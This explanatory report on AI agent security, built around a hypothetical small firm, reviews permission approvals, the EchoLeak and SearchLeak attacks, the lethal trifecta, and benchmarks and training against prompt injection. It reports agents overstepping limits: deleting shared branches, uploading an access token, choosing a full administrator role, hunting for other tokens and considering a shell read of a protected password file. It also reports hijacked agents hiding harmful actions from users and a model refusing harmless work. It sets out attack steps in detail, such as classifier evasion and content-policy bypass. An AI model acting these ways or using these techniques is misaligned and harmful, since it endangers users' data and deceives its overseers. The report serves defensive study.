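People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

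The third group did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 245 unrequested actions this group faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them. The group that was asked about every action blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points more than the third group. The model blocked about 54%, so this study doesn't show the large advantage for automated review that Anthropic found. Yan's approval requests described actions in everyday terms, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave participants more reason to look closely.

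Approval works less well when a harmful action looks like part of the task. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested agents that asked for confirmation before acting, with a model playing a novice user. The simulated user approved between 73.5% and 83.3% of malicious operations. Three real people approved between 68.5% and 77.1%, although three is too few to generalize from. Asking for confirmation made the attacks more successful. In the worst case, their success rate rose from 21.2% to 42.4%, because the user's approval made the planted goal look legitimate to the agent.

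There are still good reasons to ask users for approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

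Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Participants checked an agent more or less closely depending on time pressure, trust and the possible consequences. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may be approving only out of fatigue. They also recommend making clear whether an action can be undone, and separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

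For Marlow, this means asking Ruth to approve only a few actions that she can judge, such as sending the price list outside the firm, and not every inbox search. The request should show the recipient, the file and the email that led to the action. Ruth shouldn't rely on the assistant's account afterwards, because a hijacked agent can misreport what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a case in which the attacker instructed the agent to post a one-star review and tell the user it had five stars. Even with good requests, a person will miss some attacks, so the assistant shouldn't have permissions it doesn't need, even if someone approves its actions.

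### Mistakes by the operator

An operator can save time by giving an agent one account with access to everything. Agents can also grant more access than a task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and a classifier blocked the action. Even an agent with a narrow account may find a stronger credential. In another incident, an agent that couldn't log in began searching settings files for other access tokens.

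A shared account also makes a leak harder to investigate. Marlow could see from the mail server's log that the assistant sent the price list, but not which employee's request led to it. A label on the false note about the bookkeeper would show where the note came from, but Marlow would also need a log of which later sessions used it. Natanzi and Tang list weak monitoring and misconfigured logging among the weaknesses of deployed systems, and delayed detection as one result.

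Detailed logs also create a risk because they contain the private text that passed through the assistant. An insider could read them, or delete the entries that show what he did. Natanzi and Tang recommend dividing these powers between people. That is difficult in a firm of nine people, but Marlow could send copies of its logs to an outside service where the developer can't delete them.

Operators can also weaken an application by changing its model or system prompt without retesting. In the *CARI* experiments described earlier, the same list of forbidden actions blocked far more legitimate work with one model than with another. A prompt that works well with Marlow's current model may therefore fail with its replacement. The developer should keep a set of tests that includes ordinary requests, planted instructions and requests from staff who lack permission, and run it before each change.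 He also needs a way to restore the previous version. If the provider can update the model without telling him, he should also run the tests regularly.

### Harm without an outside attacker

An agent can cause damage even when nobody is attacking it. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models that took steps their users hadn't intended.

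In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, with no outside attacker directing them.

At Marlow, Ruth might ask the assistant to clear out old quotes, and it might delete some that customers were still considering. A filter for malicious instructions would not block her request. If the assistant could only move files to an archive, she could recover the quotes. That limit would work equally well if the instruction to delete them had come from a stranger's email.

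## How do small weaknesses combine into one breach?

A developer can test every part of an application and still release an unsafe product. Suppose Marlow's developer confirms that the inbox tool returns the right emails, the folder search respects Ruth's permissions, and the chat page displays pictures. Together, these parts could still let a stranger use an email to leak private text through a picture's address, as described earlier. None of the tests covered the rule that an outsider should never decide where the firm's files go, because no single part enforces it.

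Natanzi and Tang claim that many real attacks combine several techniques, and that defences that each target one weakness rarely add up to a secure system. The first claim has some support. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cites Brodt and colleagues, who divided prompt injection attacks into seven stages and found at least 21 documented attacks that passed through four or more. But that count doesn't show whether the parts involved would have passed their own tests, so it helps to look at one attack in detail.

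### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending one email. The attack worked when the victim later asked Copilot a work question, and it didn't require them to click anything. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), who leads the research team, describes how the attack got past each safeguard.

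To get Copilot to retrieve the email, the researchers made it long and covered many everyday office subjects, so that some chunk of it would match a wide range of questions. The email also had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected instructions, and it did because it read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Once the email was in the context window, the model followed its instructions to find the most sensitive information in that window and add it to a web address in the answer.

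Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only if they were written in the usual way. Links written in a less common way got through, which gave the researchers a leak that needed one click. Images written that way also got through and would have leaked data without a click. However, Copilot's page had a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which the browser may load content, and the attacker's site wasn't on it.

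The researchers then searched the approved sites for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. They found another in Teams that didn't require this. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

| Layer | Assumption that failed | Why it was reasonable on its own | Control that would have helped |
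|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Any email in the mailbox is fit to help answer any question | Much useful mail comes from outside | Use internal sources by default, and outside mail only when the user asks for it |
| Input classifier | An injected instruction looks different from ordinary mail | Many known attacks openly address an AI | No reliable one at this layer |
| Context window | Text the user may read is safe to combine | The user had permission to read all of it | Process outside mail without internal files present |
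| Link filter | Links follow the usual format | Most do | Remove outside addresses in every format the page can display |
| Chat page | Loading an image only displays a picture | Web pages load images constantly | Don't load images whose addresses the model wrote |
| CSP | Approved Microsoft sites won't pass data to strangers | Microsoft runs them | Exclude services that fetch outside addresses |
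| Source list | The answer names whatever influenced it | Copilot normally cites its sources | Have ordinary code list every retrieved source, which would leave a trace but not stop the leak |

Blocking images or fixing the CSP would have prevented the automatic leak but not the one that needed a click. Removing every external URL would have prevented both. Keeping external email separate from internal files would also have prevented both, even if every later control failed, but Copilot could then no longer compare a supplier's emailed quote with the project budget.

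In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) rate how well eight measures counter each part of the attack. They worked from published accounts and ran no experiments, so the ratings are informed guesses. They rate human approval highest, which seems optimistic given how often people approve dangerous commands. They don't credit monitoring outgoing traffic for private data with stopping any part.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft called the flaw critical but said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything.

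By June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had listed 14 similar leaks that came before EchoLeak, going back to April 2023, in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the change when they write that prompt injection was largely a theoretical concern before EchoLeak. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, like most of the attacks in this field. According to Ravia, EchoLeak differed because earlier leaks needed the user to point a chatbot at a malicious source, or tightly limited what could leak.

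EchoLeak only partly supports the claim that components that each pass their own tests can form an unsafe system. Retrieval, image loading and file permissions all worked as intended. The link filter failed, and a tester who tried every way of writing a link would have found the gap. But someone who tested the filter alone might have considered the gap minor, because a stray link does little harm in a chatbot that can't read private data. The official record doesn't show how the weaknesses combined. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces Microsoft's entry, which gives one cause, a form of injection, while Ravia connects the attack with three OWASP categories.

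SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search that Varonis reported in June 2026, combined three flaws. They were a link that carried instructions, a timing error in how the page displayed answers, and a Bing service that fetched outside addresses, which let the attack bypass the CSP. TechRadar reports that the flaws could do little harm separately. Together, they could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, again gives a single cause, command injection. The Bing service played the same role as the Teams service in EchoLeak, so Microsoft evidently hadn't found the second route when it closed the first.

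### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" gives a simple way to look for such combinations. An attacker can steal data from an agent if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. It doesn't matter which part of the application supplies each ability. If C_i is the set of these abilities that tool i provides, an application with n tools has the trifecta when

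C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_n = {private data, untrusted content, outside communication}

If three tools each provide a different one of the abilities, any one or two of them are safe, but all three together are not. A developer can therefore create the problem by adding a tool that is harmless in every other product that uses it.

Many tools provide more than one of the three abilities. An inbox contains private data and lets strangers add text. A tool that opens web pages brings in untrusted content and can send data out in the addresses it requests, so Marlow could combine all three abilities by connecting it to the shared folder. Willison's example of a single tool with all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

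Willison (2025) counted EchoLeak as another case of the trifecta. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes others. In each of the four below, the company had already restricted how data could leave.

| Product | Restriction | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images only from approved sites | One approved domain had lapsed, and researchers registered it |
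| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Browser tool limited to listed sites | The list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Network traffic only to listed sites | Anthropic's own service was listed, so the agent could upload files there using the attacker's account key |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Without approval, emails only to the user's own inbox | Opening the message loaded outside images |

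The trifecta fits all four cases, but this is a weak test because every data theft involves private data and a way to send it out. Only the untrusted content could be missing. The cases do show how hard it is to be sure that an agent can't send anything out. In Antigravity, the private data was also harder to protect than the designers had expected. The agent's file tools refused to open a protected password file, so the model considered reading it with a shell command instead.

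Some leaks happen without untrusted content. If Marlow's search ignores permissions, an apprentice can learn his colleagues' wages by asking an honest question. The trifecta also leaves out harms that don't involve a leak:

- **Deletion.** An outsider's email could make the assistant delete the firm's quotes even if it had no access to anything secret and no way to send messages. An agent can also delete them by misunderstanding Ruth.
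- **False answers.** A client's planted delivery date can mislead Ruth without any data leaving the firm. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests. Injected text can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.
- **Cost.** A message that makes an agent repeat a task a hundred times needs only untrusted content and a budget.

Checking that an agent lacks at least one of the three abilities is therefore a sound test for data theft, but an agent that passes may still be dangerous. Marlow's developer should also list every action the assistant can take that changes or spends something, and ask which of those he would let a stranger take.

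### How a compromise spreads between agents

Dividing the work among several agents can leave the trifecta in place if the agents pass ordinary text to each other. Marlow could use one agent to read incoming mail, another to search the files and a third to send replies, so that none has all three abilities. But the mail agent could still repeat an outsider's request in its summary, and the file agent would receive it with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

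Injected prompts can also spread by themselves. Paul and Nandy cite Lee and Tiwari (2024), who showed that an injected prompt can include an instruction for the agent to copy the prompt into its next output. Each agent that reads that output may then pass the prompt on. The email worm in NIST's taxonomy spreads between people's inboxes in the same way.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack on a group of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator divides up each job and combines the results. The others retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance with regulations and write the output. The researchers tried each kind of attack with 50 different texts, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents' system prompts contained instructions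 to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters | Kinds of attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 3 | 19% |
| Results and descriptions of tools | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the work | 3 | 28% |

The rates are probably higher than any one model's overall rate, because the researchers reported the highest of the three results for each kind of attack. The models also date from 2024. But a determined attacker could succeed more often than a fixed set of 50 texts.

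The 31% figure for messages may assume that an agent is already compromised, as most attacks of this kind do. If so, an outsider would first have to take over an agent through a tool result. If the two steps are independent, the combined chance would be 0.43 × 0.31, or about 13%. That would still be a serious risk, because attacks through the orchestrator can make the whole job fail once one agent is compromised. For example, the orchestrator might send work that needs a compliance check to the code agent, which has no such check.

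The researchers then added four defences, first separately and then together:

- **Signed messages** carry a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed. They cut the success of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%.
- **Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent** cover its format, its length and whether it contains instructions. Attacks through tools fell from 43% to 9.5%.
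- **Restricted tools** limit each agent to the functions its role requires, enforced by software outside the model. No agent could then use a tool that belonged to another role.
- **Monitoring of message patterns** looks for unexpected recipients or sequences. It cut attacks through the orchestrator from 28% to 4.5%.

The result for signatures is surprisingly good, since a signature shows only who sent a message. If Marlow's mail agent repeats an outsider's request, its software will still sign the message. The record of contributors might help if the receiving agent refused anything derived from outside mail, but the paper doesn't report how much of the improvement came from the record.

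The content checks also have a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a job with 15 messages has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.977¹⁵) of having at least one message wrongly flagged. A firm would need a quick way to release those messages, or nearly a third of such jobs could stall.

### Why stacked defences gain less than expected

Paul and Nandy reported that 4.2% of attacks succeeded against all four defences combined, although their category results average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. People often estimate the strength of such a stack by multiplying the miss rates of its filters, which is correct only if an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Under that assumption, three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack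 in 1,000.

Here is an invented example where that isn't true. Of 1,000 malicious emails, 900 openly address an AI and 100 read like ordinary business requests. Each filter catches nearly all the open ones but misses most of the disguised ones.

| Emails | Sent | Missed by one filter | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 900 | 10 | almost none |
| Disguised | 100 | 90 | 73 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 73 |

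Each filter still misses 10% overall, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as catching 90% of attacks, but the stack now misses 73 emails instead of one. An attacker who notices the difference will send only disguised emails, and 73% of those will get through.

For two filters with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the general rule is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures whether the filters tend to miss the same attacks. It is positive if they share weaknesses, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

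Two defenses can share a weakness. In EchoLeak, Copilot removed outside links and outside images, but the same unusual format got past both checks. Classifiers from different vendors may also share weaknesses. Ravia says that good collections of real injected prompts are scarce, so several companies could easily train on much the same examples. Using a second language model to check the first carries a similar risk, because the same wording may mislead both.

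Paul and Nandy's results allow a rough test of the multiplication rule. For attacks through the orchestrator, the four defences separately reduced the success rate from 28% to 18%, 22%, 16% and 4.5%. If their effects were independent, the rate with all four would be

28% × (18/28) × (22/28) × (16/28) × (4.5/28) ≈ 1.3%

The same calculation for the other categories gives the middle column below.

| Where the attack enters | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
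|---|---|---|
| User's request | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tools | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 1.3% | 3.4% |

Only the orchestrator did worse than predicted, by about three attacks out of 150. In the other cases, the combined defences did slightly better than multiplying would suggest. The four defences complemented each other, perhaps because they work in quite different ways. But the researchers didn't design their attack texts to beat all four together, and an attacker who knew about the defences would look for text that did.

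People disagree about how much to rely on redundancy. In September 2025, The Economist argued that AI companies should learn from Victorian engineers, who built in large safety margins because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison objects that this approach doesn't suit security, where even 99% is a failing grade because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The Victorian engineers were guarding against poor materials, not an adversary searching for weak points.

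Even so, the extra layers of defense made the EchoLeak attack harder. Once the researchers got past the link filter, they could leak data with a click, but because of the CSP, they needed a separate flaw to leak it without one. If Marlow already has a classifier for incoming mail, a second one trained on similar examples may add little. A fixed list of people who may receive attachments would add more, because an attacker can't add a name to the list by rewording an email.

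## How often do injected instructions succeed, and does training against them help?

The same model could look almost perfect or quite weak at resisting injected instructions, depending on how it is tested. If a vendor says its model resists 99.5% of them, the vendor may have used old attacks that the model's developer already knew about, or hired people to break this particular model. The percentage may describe single attempts, or whole tasks that an attacker repeatedly tried to disrupt.

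### What a success rate counts

The easiest test to run uses fixed attacks. Testers take a published collection of injected texts, put them in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, and count how often the agent follows them. The most popular collection is AgentDojo, which pairs 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts with tasks an attacker might want done. Anyone can repeat a fixed test, but developers can train on similar texts, and a real attacker whose text fails will write another.

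*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive" attack. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker tries an injected text, watches what the agent does and revises the text. A demanding test lets the attacker do both. Many such tests use one language model to write the texts and another to judge how close each came to working.

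Testers also have to choose what to divide by. A per-attempt rate is the share of all texts sent that succeed. A per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one text succeeds within a set number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.5%, this gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 99.5% resistance for a model that would fail in most scenarios against an attacker who tried 500 times.

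Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Attackers learn from failure, so their later texts may be better, and the true risk may be higher than the formula predicts. But attempts on the same scenario also share its difficulty. If a model reliably ignores one request to forward a file, it will probably ignore the same request in slightly different words, and the formula will overestimate the risk.

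SEP, the test that hid a question about crows in unrelated text, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains a particular word. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate".

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

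*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reports on a competition in which skilled people attacked 13 leading models for prize money. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

Each scenario began with the agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or repairing code. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an incoming message or a comment in a file. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer to the user.

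The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

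The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far attempts can be from independent. It faced about 12,000 of them, which would be 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. If each had had the same 0.5% chance, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken, not 13. Suppose instead that attacks could succeed only in those 13, where the rate per attempt would then be about 1.4%. For a scenario picked at random, the chance of a break would be:

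| Attempts | If every scenario is equally weak | If only 13 of 37 can be broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 27% |
| 500 | 92% | 35% |

The true value probably lies between those in the two columns, because more attempts might have broken some of the other 24. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

An attacker who finds a way past a strong model can often reuse it on other models. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios in the full collection.

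The headline rates leave out attacks that the agent's answer revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer hid this in roughly half of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer hid this about a quarter of the time. If Marlow's assistant sent the price list to a stranger and then told Ruth, she would know about it, but the stranger would still have the list.

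Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. The organisers therefore call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test multi-turn attacks. But the count may be slightly too low, because participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and a successful attempt that nobody submitted counted as a failure. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

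### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attacks to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

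The table shows the attack success rate for six of the defences against prompt injection, measured here as the share of test scenarios that automated adaptive attacks broke.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
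| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

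Human attackers succeeded even more often than automated search. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A single attacker would probably have succeeded in fewer.

The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they didn't limit the attackers to a realistic budget. For the classifiers, they also let the attacking software see how confident the classifier was about each text, which a commercial product might hide. Their results show that a low score on fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop someone who keeps trying, but Marlow can't use them to estimate how likely a break-in is.

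### Guard models and the work they block

PromptGuard and PIGuard are guard models, separate classifiers that check text entering or leaving the main model for attacks. Developers like them because they can add one to an existing product without retraining anything. He et al. measured the drawbacks of guard models using a small model, Qwen3-4B, and five kinds of fixed attack from AgentDojo.

| Guard model | Scenarios where the attack succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | User's task completed without an attack |
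|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

Both guards stopped most of these attacks, but they also blocked much of the user's work, because they discard the whole text when they find something suspicious in it. If the supplier's email contained a planted request, the guard would discard the delivery dates that Marlow's assistant needed along with it. Without an attack, the guards did not harm Qwen3-4B's work, but on Llama-3.1-8B, PromptGuard cut the share of tasks completed from 40.2% to 32.0%, and PIGuard cut it to 35.1%.

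A stricter guard would make this worse. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like routine workplace notes, so a guard could catch them only by also flagging many genuine notes. They still consider guard models useful for blocking simple, opportunistic attacks. Marlow could reasonably use one for this, as long as the firm doesn't give the assistant more authority because the guard is there.

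### The case for training

Meta-SecAlign's developers had trained it on weak attacks made from a fixed template, so its failure doesn't show that training against injection can't work. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition researchers had the same problem, and got real protection from adversarial training only when they generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

Commercial models have improved a great deal since the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the competition's successful attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16%. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1% of attacks from the competition. However, these are fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the newer models. The organisers had also given developers the attacks on their own models to help with research,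 so some developers may have trained on them.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for training, because they tested their model with kinds of adaptive attacks that were not used in its training. They began with a flaw in Meta-SecAlign's training method, direct preference optimization, which keeps the new model close to the original. This preserves the model's other abilities, but on text that contains planted instructions, it also preserves some of the original's tendency to follow them.

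SecPO, the method they propose, compares the new model with the original's behaviour on clean text instead:

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x_inj) / π_orig(y_w | x_clean) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x_inj) / π_orig(y_l | x_clean) ] )

π is the model in training, and π_orig is the original model. The input x_inj contains a planted instruction, and x_clean is the same input without it. The response y_w answers the user, and y_l follows the planted instruction. As before, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a difference between the two models counts. Standard direct preference optimization uses x_inj in all four places.

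The researchers reason that an ideal model would respond to text with injected instructions exactly as the original model responds to the same text without them. Nobody has that ideal model, but the researchers planted the instructions themselves, so they can remove them and use the original model's response as the target. For Marlow, if an email asks about delivery dates and then demands the price list, the target would be the original model's reply to an email that asked only about delivery dates.

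Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training. For each example, they used software to try up to 240 planted texts on the current version of a small Llama model, then trained the model on the most effective one. They reused these examples to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The first three rows of the table show the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
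|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per scenario | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, 1,838 harder fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The second row covers adaptive attacks of the kind Nasr and colleagues used to defeat Meta-SecAlign. These attacks succeeded in 7 of 80 scenarios against SecPO, which left the model as useful as before. Both changes helped in a separate test on the small Llama model, where adversarial training cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further, to 12.3%.

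Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, report a similar improvement from another method. They let small models follow planted instructions, then trained the models on explanations of why the safe action would have been better. An adaptive attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and less than 20% of the time against their model.

### What SecPO leaves open

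The attacks that still succeeded against SecPO often presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. SecPO trains a model to ignore every instruction in outside text. An assistant like Marlow's has the harder task of acting on the supplier's request to confirm sizes while ignoring his request for the price list. Chen and colleagues call this an open problem.

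The successful attacks weren't expensive either. Among the AgentDojo scenarios that broke, SecPO raised the average cost of breaking one from $5.92 to $34.90. That would discourage someone sending junk mail to thousands of firms, but not someone after one firm's bank details. The tests also assumed that the application correctly labels all outside text as untrusted, and they used models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

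Chen and colleagues also report that attacks on DTaP succeeded in 20.8% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 7.6% for SecPO. The models can't be ranked on these figures, because each ran inside different agent software and another team produced the Claude result. But the figures suggest that good training can bring a fairly small open model into the same range as much larger commercial ones.

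A model's resistance to injected instructions may come partly from refusing legitimate work. In AgentDyn, a test in which the agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, with or without SecPO. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Claude's lower score to excessive refusals, and they do not think prompt injection is solved.

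### More attacks, but a weaker defence

Adversarial training needs a supply of attacks, and software can now produce thousands. *PIPETTE* (He et al., November 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, suggests that a larger supply isn't always better. The researchers ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

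They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 scenarios. The most effective attack succeeded in 19 scenarios against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the other. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 scenarios because simple attacks already succeeded in them against the unprotected model, so the rates describe known weak spots, not typical tasks.

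PISmith's collection also gave worse protection in two of the other three comparisons, which used another model or training method, but only by one or two scenarios out of 40. The study is therefore evidence that a high success rate doesn't guarantee good training data, but weaker evidence that it makes the data worse.

He and his colleagues think the attack programs kept repeating themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by rewording that trick for every task. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of the same trick. PIPETTE gives the attack program an extra reward for successful texts that use a technique it hasn't found before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for.

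The next table gives the share of the 40 scenarios that the stronger of two adaptive attacks broke within 248 attempts.

| Model | Without extra training | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to rank instructions by role. The attack still succeeded in 37 of 40 scenarios, so that training wasn't enough by itself. PIPETTE made little difference to ordinary work. When there was no attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of tasks with PIPETTE, compared with 93.8% before.

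However, the attack texts came from a model with only 4 billion weights, and a stronger attacker would probably have done better. Attacker strength can make a large difference. Adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign in 12.5% of scenarios for He and colleagues, 78.8% for Chen and colleagues and 96% for Nasr and colleagues. The three teams used different base models and scenarios as well as different attackers, so their rates can't be compared directly.

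### Harmless goals and a stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues' November 2026 test, described earlier, used 100 scenarios in which an attacker tried to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. It saw what the model did each time but not the model's reasoning. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

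This table gives the share of scenarios broken when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

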